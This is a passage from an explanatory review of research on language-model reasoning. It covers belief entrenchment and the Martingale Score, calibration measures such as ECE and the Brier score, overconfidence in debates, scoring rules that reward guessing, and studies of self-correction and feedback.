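The researchers then gave one model's reasoning to another. They chose cases where the reasoning contained enough information to support an answer that the second model hadn't favoured. Mistral-7B adopted the answer supported by OLMo2-7B's reasoning 83% of the time when its own belief was weak, but only 51% of the time when its belief was strong. With the roles reversed, the figures were 78% and 50%. The second model hadn't written the reasoning, so its resistance came from its existing belief about the question. Such resistance isn't always a fault,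 because a model that is confident for good reason should be slow to accept another model's argument. All three models in the study were small, and none had the training that makes a reasoning model backtrack and try again.

### Measuring entrenchment

All these studies depend on questions with known answers. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to detect belief entrenchment without known answers. Belief entrenchment is a tendency of further reasoning to move a belief towards the side it already favoured, whatever the evidence.

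The measure relies on a property of good reasoning. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 30% chance that a patient has an infection, and orders a test. She expects a positive result 40% of the time, which would raise her estimate to 60%, and a negative result 60% of the time, which would lower it to 10%. The average of her possible later estimates is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3, exactly where she started. If the average came out higher, she would already have grounds to raise her estimate before seeing the result. Her present belief therefore gives her no way to predict the direction of the next change. Statisticians call this the martingale property:

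E[Δb | b = p] = 0 for every p

Here b is the present belief, as a probability, and Δb is the change that follows. To test for the property, He and colleagues collect many pairs of b and Δb and fit a straight line:

Δb = β₀ + β₁b + ε

The Martingale Score is the fitted value of the slope β₁. For a reasoner with the martingale property, it should be close to zero. An invented example with four questions shows how the calculation works:

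| Belief before reasoning | Belief after reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | +0.10 |

The average starting belief is 0.5 and the average change is 0. To get the slope, multiply each belief's distance from 0.5 by its change, add up the results, and divide by the sum of the squared distances:

β₁ = (0.03 + 0.005 + 0.005 + 0.03) / (0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09) = 0.07 / 0.20 = 0.35

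Every belief moved further in the direction it already leaned. A negative slope would mean that beliefs tended to move back towards the middle.

He and colleagues scored six models on three kinds of question. Some asked for forecasts of events that took place after the models' training. Others came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite counterarguments. For the rest, the model had to decide whether an academic conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. GPT-4o acted as judge, reading the reasoning and giving a probability for "yes" after each step. With no special instructions to the models, the scores were:

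| Model | Forecasts | ChangeMyView | Paper reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

Only GPT-4o's score on forecasts did not differ significantly from zero. The scores are small compared with the 0.35 in the example, but they are for one step of reasoning. If a slope of 0.1 held at every step, a belief that started 10 points above the neutral level would be 16 points above it after five steps. Every model's score was lowest on forecasts and higher where the answer depended on judgement. When He and colleagues analysed all their conditions together, DeepSeek-R1 was the only model that differed clearly from the rest, and it showed less entrenchment. It was also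 the only one of the six trained to reason at length, which is encouraging, but one model is not enough to establish a pattern.

Instructions to the models had little effect on the average score. It was 0.075 without instructions, 0.072 when a prompt told the model to be critical of its prior opinion, and 0.082 when a prompt told it to argue only for its existing belief. These differences are smaller than the margins of error. On forecasts, the one-sided prompt did raise most models' scores. It should also have raised scores on paper reviews if the measure works as intended, but there it produced the only three negative scores among the 54 chain-of-thought results.

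He and colleagues also had two copies of a model debate each other. On forecasts, none of the debate scores differed significantly from zero. But on paper reviews, debate scored higher than ordinary reasoning in 13 of 18 comparisons, so debate doesn't solve the problem for every kind of task.

### Is outward movement always a fault?

Good reasoning can also produce a positive score if a model's first beliefs are too cautious. Suppose the answer turns out to be yes 90% of the time when the model initially gives yes a probability of 80%, and 10% of the time when it gives yes a probability of 20%. Good reasoning should then raise the 80% estimates and lower the 20% estimates, which will make the score positive.

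Strictly speaking, this is still a failure, because a well-calibrated reasoner (one whose stated probabilities match how often it is right) would have started at 90%. But the failure is in the starting point, and the reasoning repairs it. The score can't separate this from entrenchment, whereas the outcomes can. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and what happened, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better. Consider a model that moves from 80% to 90% on a group of questions:

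| Share of answers that are yes | Brier score at 80% | Brier score at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 70% | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The movement is the same in every row, but it improves the forecasts only in the first.

The evidence on real outcomes is mixed. Across He and colleagues' tests, reasoning moved beliefs towards the truth slightly more often than away from it, so some of the outward movement may have been justified. But conditions with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores on forecasts. On the fitted line, a condition with a score of zero did slightly better than always answering 50%, and one with a score of 0.04 did worse, so underconfidence probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Because this compares different models and prompts, it doesn't show that entrenchment caused the poor forecasts. He and colleagues found no such link for paper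 reviews. A more direct test would check how well calibrated the initial beliefs were and compare Brier scores before and after reasoning on the same questions.

The way they measured beliefs raises a separate problem. They asked the judge, GPT-4o, for its own probability, as an independent observer, after it read each step. The scores therefore record how the text changed GPT-4o's estimate, which may differ from what the reasoning model would have said. If a model settles on an answer before it writes and reveals its case gradually, a judge could become steadily more convinced while the model's own belief stays the same. Other judges gave similar scores, including two people who rated about 20 problems each (correlations with GPT-4o of 0.88 and 0.72). Their agreement shows that readers respond to the text in similar ways, which is useful to know because one-sided reasoning would mislead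 readers.

### Doubting a belief and keeping it

In *TuringSpace*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked in detail at what a model does when it has a chance to correct itself, which average changes in belief don't show. They built 125 visual puzzles that a model solves by clicking and dragging on a web page, like the CAPTCHA tests that websites use to block bots. People solved 94% of the puzzles, while the best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 74%.

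To study the reasoning, the researchers took all 293 failed attempts by three openly available models, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-27B, on one version of each puzzle. After reading a sample, they concluded that each failure came from one decisive wrong belief, such as a misreading of the screen. Claude Opus 5.5 then labelled every attempt, and one researcher checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 92% of them.

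In 68% of the attempts, the wrong belief appeared within the first two steps. In half of the attempts, it appeared within the first 18% of the reasoning text. The models questioned the belief at least once in 89.4% of attempts but had given it up by the end in only 7.5%. They switched to the correct belief in 6.5%, almost always after the screen showed that the puzzle could no longer be solved.

The 7.5% comes only from failed attempts, so it doesn't measure how often these models correct themselves overall. It leaves out any attempt in which a model noticed its mistake and went on to solve the puzzle. The three models succeeded in 82 of 375 attempts, and nobody has counted how many of those successes involved a correction. The figure does show that expressions of doubt are a poor sign that a model will change its mind. A reader who took a model's questioning of its own assumption as evidence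 of careful checking would have been wrong in most of these failures.

In 58 attempts, a model worked out all or most of the correct solution and supported it with an observation or a calculation. In 36 of these, it then went back to its first belief. In one puzzle, the model had to work out where a falling block would land. It computed the right cell and stated it as its conclusion, but because it was unsure how far the block would fall, it submitted the cell it had first chosen.

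Much of the remaining reasoning supported the wrong belief. In 74% of the failed attempts, the model reported a detail that wasn't in the screenshot. In 66%, it relied on an assumption about how such puzzles usually work, with no evidence for it on the screen. It also submitted an answer in 55% of attempts while still unsure, expecting feedback and a second try.

Ding and colleagues conclude that the models invent evidence to defend their beliefs. But these models often misread screenshots, so an invented detail could be just another misreading. The better evidence for defence is that inventions appeared in 86% of the 36 attempts that rejected a correct solution, compared with 55% of the 31 attempts that never questioned the first belief. For unsupported assumptions about such puzzles, the gap was wider, at 89% and 16%. However, the groups are small, and attempts that consider two solutions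 probably run longer, which leaves more room for false statements. Inventions did become more common with length, from 58% in the shortest quarter of each model's attempts to 85% in the longest. A researcher could settle the question by rerunning the models from the point where the right solution appears, with and without the earlier wrong belief in the text.

### When longer reasoning repairs a mistake

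The best evidence in favour of longer reasoning comes from the same puzzles. Ding and colleagues ran four models on all 125 at every available setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much a model writes before it acts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 29.6% of the puzzles at its lowest setting and 74.4% at its highest. GPT-6 Astra improved from 67.2% to 83.2% and GPT-6 Sol from 28.8% to 52.8%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash solved about a third or slightly fewer at every setting. Each model attempted the same puzzles at every setting, so the gains are a real effect of effort. However, they don't show whether the extra reasoning corrected early mistakes or prevented them by making the models examine the screen more carefully at the start.

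Across ten models at medium effort, those that wrote more solved fewer puzzles. GPT-6 Astra used an average of 319 tokens of reasoning per attempt, while Kimi K3 used about 24,000 and solved 32%. Ding and colleagues suggest that stronger models put more effort into the puzzles that need it, since Astra wrote 2.3 times as much on the hardest quarter of the puzzles as on the easiest. That can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote almost equal amounts on both and gained more from extra effort than any other model.

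How much reasoning helps also depends on the kind of problem. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, writing out the reasoning raised OLMo2-7B's accuracy on algebra word problems from 24% to 53% but lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on common-sense questions from 71% to 69%. Without reasoning, the models did little better than guessing on the algebra, so they had few firm beliefs to overcome. A model can also check its answer against a calculation. On questions that required several facts, Mistral-7B gained 3.5 points from reasoning when it had to recall the facts itself and 7.4 points when the researchers supplied them.

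If a model misreads a scene, more reasoning about it may not help. Ding and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on solved examples from the same puzzle generators. It learned to act without written reasoning, and its success rate rose from 1.6% to 33.1%, slightly above Kimi K3's. New evidence doesn't always help either. Even for the three strongest models, perception errors accounted for 85 of 129 failures on puzzles that showed a new screenshot after every action.

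Longer reasoning can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, and models are bad at detecting this. Shen and Yao recorded the answer Qwen3-8B favoured partway through its reasoning and compared it with the final one. When the two differed, they removed the labels and asked the model to choose between them. It picked the final answer more than 95% of the time. When only the earlier answer was right, it chose that answer 6.7% of the time on MMLU-Pro and never on MuSR.

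They had more success when they passed such disagreements to three other models, which answered the question without seeing either candidate. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several linked facts, this raised the accuracy of the smaller Qwen3-4B from 59% to 66%. The average gain over seven sets of questions was about three points, although the method used the other models on only about 17% of questions.

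## Overstated confidence

Readers could guard against many of these mistakes if a model gave a reasonably accurate estimate of how likely each answer was to be right. Suppose a model answers ten questions and states 90% confidence each time. If nine answers are right, the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its share of right answers. If only six are right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Researchers measure calibration over many answers because a single wrong answer at 90% confidence is only weak evidence of overconfidence, since even a well-calibrated model would get about one in ten wrong.

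### Scoring a model's confidence

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), a researcher sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%. For each bin b, the researcher finds the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers, then averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |conf_b − acc_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in the bin and N is the total. The ten answers above all fall in one bin, so the ECE is |0.9 − 0.6| = 0.3.

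Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model gives five answers at 60% confidence, all of them right, and five at 90%, of which two are right. In separate bins, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.4 and 0.5, so the ECE is 0.45. In one wide bin, the average confidence is 0.75 and the share of right answers is 0.7, so the ECE falls to 0.05 because underconfidence and overconfidence cancel out. ECE also ignores whether the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that gave ten answers at 60% confidence and got six right would have a perfect ECE of 0, but its confidence would not help find the four mistakes.

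The Brier score, which the previous section used for forecasts, needs no bins. With q for the stated confidence and a for the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), it is

Brier = (1/N) Σ (qᵢ − aᵢ)²

An overconfident model that states 90% confidence in each of ten answers but gets only six right has a Brier score of (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33, where lower is better. Stating 60% each time would have scored 0.24, and even stating 50% each time would have scored better, at 0.25.

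A model can't improve its expected Brier score by misstating its confidence. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the expected score for stating q is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is lowest when q = p. The last term doesn't depend on q. It shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1, so a low Brier score may partly reflect how much a model knows. Many studies therefore also report the AUC, here a measure of how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

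### Confidence in words and in token probabilities

Researchers can measure a model's confidence by the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer, such as "B" in a multiple-choice test, or by the number it writes when asked how sure it is. The model generates that number like any other text, and it may not match the token probabilities.

Token probabilities tend to be well calibrated after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. If a model regularly gave too much probability to the continuations it rated most likely, lowering those probabilities would reduce its prediction error, so training tends to remove the bias. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and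 less so after reinforcement learning.

Reasoning can also inflate the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens in its final answer. By the time the model writes that answer, the chain of thought usually contains it already, so the next few words are almost certain however poor the reasoning was. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the average probability of these tokens as a measure of a reasoning model's confidence. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, the ECE was 0.36. The token probabilities still carried some information there, with an AUC of 0.72, the highest of any method in that test, but on mathematics their AUC was 0.52, close to guessing.

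Most recent studies ask models to state how confident they are, partly because companies often don't release their models' token probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cautions that the numbers models give may partly reflect how they follow instructions or respond to the wording of the prompt.

### Measurements from 2026

Stated confidence is more informative in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), the average correlation between stated confidence and the actual chance of being right was 0.94 for five reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 0.48 for the other models. A high correlation doesn't rule out overconfidence, since a model that always overstated its chance of being right by 30 points would have a perfect correlation. Overconfidence in the study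 also increased as tasks became harder.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, particular words in well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing at random among the four options and stating 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about level with the one human volunteer, who scored 0.105 with a minute per question. Five models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test. More reasoning helped GPT-5 up to a point: its score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort.

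The clearest sign of improvement comes from *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). In its June group of models, Llama 4 Maverick had an average confidence of 87.5% and an accuracy of 58.3%. In the July group, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence and accuracy differed by only 0.1 points, and Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points. Some of the June models, including Llama 4 Maverick, were already old, so the contrast reflects more than a month of progress. The comparison also covers only one task.

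GPT-5.6 Sol also looks well calibrated on a second easy task. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several models a chart-reading quiz. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was 97.9% and its accuracy was 97.1%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence was 97.8% and its accuracy was 84.3%. A model that always gives a confidence near 100% will appear well calibrated whenever the questions are easy enough. On harder questions, which required models to search a folder of financial documents, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy was 83% with only the relevant documents and 79% with irrelevant ones added. According to Sánchez, the models gave the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. That test had only 41 questions, and his audit found that several of its conclusions depended on how the automatic grader marked answers.

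The largest gap appeared in research mathematics. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, give a probability for each, and then try to settle them. After the researchers removed problems that had already been solved or had no clear true-or-false form, 87 remained. The model's probabilities averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it found nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by stating 50% for every problem.

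Some of that gap comes from selection. Anyone who estimates the difficulty of many problems and keeps only the most promising will keep a disproportionate number that are harder than they thought. But Khaitan and colleagues also describe a recurring mistake, in which the model treated a plausible reduction to a simpler problem as nearly a proof. It gave one conjecture a 90% chance and then got stuck on the remaining inequalities. Its estimates were still useful for choosing between problems, since it solved four of the 17 to which it gave at least 75% and five of the other 70.

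Models can also be badly calibrated on proofs set by others. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that none of the models it tested was well calibrated. In the worst confidence bin, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 50 points for GPT-5.2 and 75 for Gemini 3.1.

### Two debaters who both expect to win

All these tests need some way to mark the answers. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, avoided this by having models debate each other. Only one side can win a debate, so the chances of winning that two well-calibrated debaters give themselves should add up to about 100%, whoever wins.

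Prasad and Nguyen arranged 60 debates between pairs drawn from ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, on six questions of policy. Each side wrote an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, the model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning and explained its bet. Before the second and third speeches, it could read both sides' speeches from earlier rounds. Prasad and Nguyen then repeated the debates with identical copies of a model on both sides, and again after telling the copies that each had exactly a 50% chance of winning.

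| Debaters | Average bet after opening | After rebuttal | After final speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Identical copies | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Identical copies, told that their chance was 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides finished by claiming at least a 75% chance of winning. Telling the models the true odds prevented such extreme cases but didn't stop their average confidence from rising. Most of that rise came between the opening and the rebuttal, and the last increase, from 55.8% to 57.1%, was too small to distinguish from chance.

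The average across both sides should be 50% in every round, so each row shows growing overconfidence. The bets also violate the martingale property, because their rise was predictable. The order of events may be part of the cause. Each model bet just after writing its own speech and before seeing its opponent's speech from the same round, so the latest argument in its context always favoured its own side. A well-calibrated debater would still allow for the speech it hadn't read. A model told to argue for one side may also treat a confident bet as part of the role, in which case the bet is weak evidence of the estimate it would give as an outsider.

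The wording of the instructions made a difference. When Prasad and Nguyen asked the models to consider why the opponent might win as well as why they would, the average bet rose by only three points, from 67.0% to 70.1%. People are also overconfident before debates. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which American college debaters put their own chances at 65% on average, though the students' estimates varied much more than the models' did. Opposition from a rival made these models more confident, but criticism from a user can make a model abandon a right answer.

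### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues trace much of the problem to the way developers grade models. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Pretraining makes such errors likely because no pattern in the text lets a model work out a birthday. Under the assumptions of their proof, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

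Later training could teach the model to write "I don't know", but most tests discourage it. Suppose a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A guess with a chance p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing is never worse on average than writing "I don't know". Even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

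A penalty changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points, the expected score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

and this is above 0 only if p > L / (1 + L). To make a model answer only when its chance of being right exceeds some threshold t, set t = L / (1 + L) and solve for L:

L = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3 points, and 90% requires 9. The model also has to be given the penalty, since the right level of caution depends on it.

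*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version in *Nature*, tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 4,326 factual questions. The instructions stated how much credit a model would get for abstaining. The models abstained more as the stakes rose, but not enough. Under scoring equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer, all four scored below zero and would have done better by never answering.

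The researchers also tried a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who wanted a high place on a leaderboard would have reason to leave it out. When the instructions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty. (With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

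Right-or-wrong grading explains why a model answers when it should abstain. It explains less well why a model claims to be 90% sure of its guess, because the grade doesn't depend on the stated confidence. Training on human preferences could encourage such claims if people, or the reward models that predict their ratings, prefer answers that sound certain. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists this as one source of overconfidence, and Prasad and Nguyen cite work by Leng and colleagues which found that preference training biases models towards stating high certainty even when they are wrong. GPT-4's loss of calibration after reinforcement learning fits this account, but other parts of that training could also have caused it.

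Overconfidence can also arise without human raters. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA with a reward only for correct answers. It then answered 63.0% of questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that always claimed 100% confidence would have had the same ECE and AUC. Qwen2.5-7B was already overconfident before this training, with an ECE of 0.53 and an accuracy of 39.7%, so good token calibration after pretraining evidently doesn't carry over to confidence expressed in words. One possible reason, which Prasad and Nguyen mention, is that training text contains many more successful answers than failures or expressions of doubt.

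### Adding confidence to the reward

If the trouble is that nothing in the reward depends on the stated confidence, the obvious remedy is to make the reward depend on it. Damani and colleagues had the model write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence q, and subtracted the Brier score from the usual reward:

R = a − (q − a)²

As before, a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%.

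One might worry that a model could do well under this rule by giving answers it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The expected reward shows why this doesn't pay. For an answer with a chance p of being right, it is

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)²

The best q is again p, which gives an expected reward of p². This is largest for the answer most likely to be right, so accuracy and calibration don't conflict. Not every scoring rule has this property. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the Brier term, a well-calibrated answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of about −0.19, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, gets 0.

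Unlike the penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose, this reward doesn't teach a model to abstain, because p² is never negative. The model still guesses, but the reward encourages it to say that it is guessing.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing some of the relevant paragraphs so that many questions lacked the evidence needed to answer them. They also tested the model on six other sets of questions.

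| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other questions | ECE on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration term removed nearly all the calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. Much of the gain came from lowering the model's confidence overall. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.24. The trained model scored 0.21, so it had learned only a modest amount about which of its answers were wrong. On unfamiliar questions, its calibration error was still large, at 0.21, and across repeated runs it sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

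The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis of uncertainty did. Asking the model trained only for correctness to write this analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained for calibration had an ECE of 0.09 even without it. The results on mathematics were less impressive. The reward reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, but a separate classifier, which required running a second large model, did equally well when trained to predict which answers were right.

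A later paper, *CALIBER* (2026), distinguishes confidence stated before reasoning, about whether the model can solve the question, from confidence stated afterwards, about whether its particular answer is right. It trains the first against the results of a group of attempts and the second against the result of a single attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's estimates for the conjectures were of the first kind, so a reward like Damani and colleagues', which scores only confidence stated after the model has answered, wouldn't train them directly.

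*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) examined how training a model to express uncertainty changes its mistakes. After the training, the model gave most of its wrong answers with low confidence. Based on the model's activations, the paper concludes that information about uncertainty was already present after pretraining, and that the extra training mainly improved how the model put it into words.

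## When a model is wrong and is told so

An overconfident model can still reach the right answer if it reconsiders, whether on its own, after a user objects, or after a program it is using returns an error. Researchers first studied the simplest case, in which the model rechecks its answer without outside help.

### Asking a model to check its own work

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested what they call intrinsic self-correction, in which a model tries to correct its answer without outside feedback. They had a model answer a question, review its answer for problems, and then answer again using the review. Earlier studies had reported large gains from such reviews, but their software checked each answer against an answer key and stopped as soon as the model was right. Huang and colleagues ran the test with and without the key.

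| Model and questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Reviews with an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

With the answer key, accuracy could only rise, because the model never had the chance to change a right answer to a wrong one. Accuracy fell in every row of the table when the key wasn't used.

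GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on the mathematics questions about three-quarters of the time. Its accuracy fell because it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, not because it was stubborn. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was correct. The request for a review may also have led them to change answers, especially on the common-sense questions, where the wrong options often look relevant. Rewording the request didn't help. When the researchers asked Llama 2 to verify whether its answer was correct, its accuracy on common sense fell from 64% to 24% after one review.

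A debate between three copies of GPT-3.5 raised accuracy on the mathematics problems from 76.7% to 83.0%, using nine responses. A majority vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%, so the gain probably came from having more answers to choose from, not from the criticism.

### The same mistake in two places

A model may fail to correct a mistake because it lacks the necessary knowledge or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) distinguishes these cases by placing the same mistake in either the user's message or the model's own reply. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the researcher starts the model's reply with "The answer is 3". In Tsui's example, the model corrects the user in the first version but ends its reply without correcting the mistake in the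 second.

Tsui calls the difference a blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (share right with the mistake in the model's reply) / (share right with the mistake in the user's message)

Tsui tested 14 openly available models, none of them reasoning models, on problems ranging from trivial sums to mathematics in which the planted mistakes came from real model solutions. A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate falls when a mistake is in its own reply instead of the user's message. A model that recovered from 80% of the mistakes in a user's message but only 28% of the same mistakes in its own reply would have a blind spot of 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 65%. The average for the 14 models was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

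When Tsui added the single word "Wait" after the mistake, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. This suggests that the models already knew enough to correct many of these mistakes but needed a cue to do it. Tsui traces the problem to the examples used to train chat models, which are mostly polished answers. In several common collections, the median example contains no words such as "Wait" or "Hmm" that signal a second thought. In two collections written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 and 170 such words, respectively. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of those two collections reduced its blind spot by 76%, although almost none of the examples were about mathematics.

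The two versions of the test differ in where the mistake appears as well as in whose it is. The model starts a fresh reply when the mistake is in the user's message, but when the mistake is in its own reply, that reply already looks finished, so the model is likely to stop there. Adding "Wait" makes stopping unlikely. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the speaker from the position in the conversation. Every planted answer was also wrong, so reconsidering could only help. The results from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 show that reconsidering can lower accuracy when most of the answers are right.

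Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made and not corrected, and showed them to the same models as if a user had written them. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a minimum for the share of mistakes that models know enough to catch in their own work, since they may not have known enough to correct the rest. The blind spot of 64.5% is therefore not an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use.

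### Training a model to correct itself

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced SCoRe, a method that rewards a model for improving on its own earlier attempts. Before this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored about 11 points lower on its second attempt at a set of mathematics problems than on its first. After the training, it scored 4.4 points higher on its second attempt, which the paper describes as the first significantly positive result for intrinsic self-correction.

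A rival method trained the model on ready-made pairs of answers. It taught the model to repair faulty programs supplied by the researchers nearly as well as SCoRe did, but it made the model worse at correcting programs it had just written. As in Tsui's experiment, skill at fixing mistakes in supplied text didn't carry over to the model's own output.

Reasoning models don't need a separate second attempt, because they can backtrack within one chain of thought. A reward for the right final answer also rewards any correction that led to it. Tsui found that the blind spot of these models was small and sometimes negative. When it was negative, they recovered more often from a mistake in their own text than from one in other text. Qwen3-32B shows the difference within one model, because users can turn its reasoning on or off. It recovered from 4.5% of planted mistakes with reasoning off, 79.3%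 with reasoning off and "Wait" added, and 89.4% with reasoning on.

The pessimistic conclusion of 2023 is therefore out of date for mistakes of this kind. It may still hold where a model has nothing to check its work against. Ding and colleagues tested reasoning models on visual puzzles and found that they often questioned a wrong belief but rarely gave it up.

### Ten attempts with a well-informed helper

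Outside feedback can give a model a reliable judgement that its answer is wrong, which its own review lacks. *FEEDBACK FRICTION* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models use such feedback under nearly ideal conditions. A solver model answered a question. If it was wrong, a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, read the attempt, the correct answer and, where one existed, a full solution, then explained what had gone wrong. A filter removed the correct answer from the explanation. The solver then tried again, for up to ten rounds, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them in the prompt.

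The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. The researchers compared each solver's accuracy with that of an ideal solver that made full use of the feedback. This target can be below 100% because some of the feedback was faulty. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. After ten rounds, even the best solvers were 15 to 25 points below the target on AIME, an American mathematics contest, and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. On five-digit multiplication, both versions of Claude became almost perfect. When the researchers changed the rules of arithmetic so that ordinary-looking numbers had to be multiplied in base 16, no solver exceeded 20% accuracy.

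After ten rounds of feedback, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy on AIME was 26.7 percentage points higher with explanations from GPT-4.1 mini than when the model was told only that its answer was wrong.

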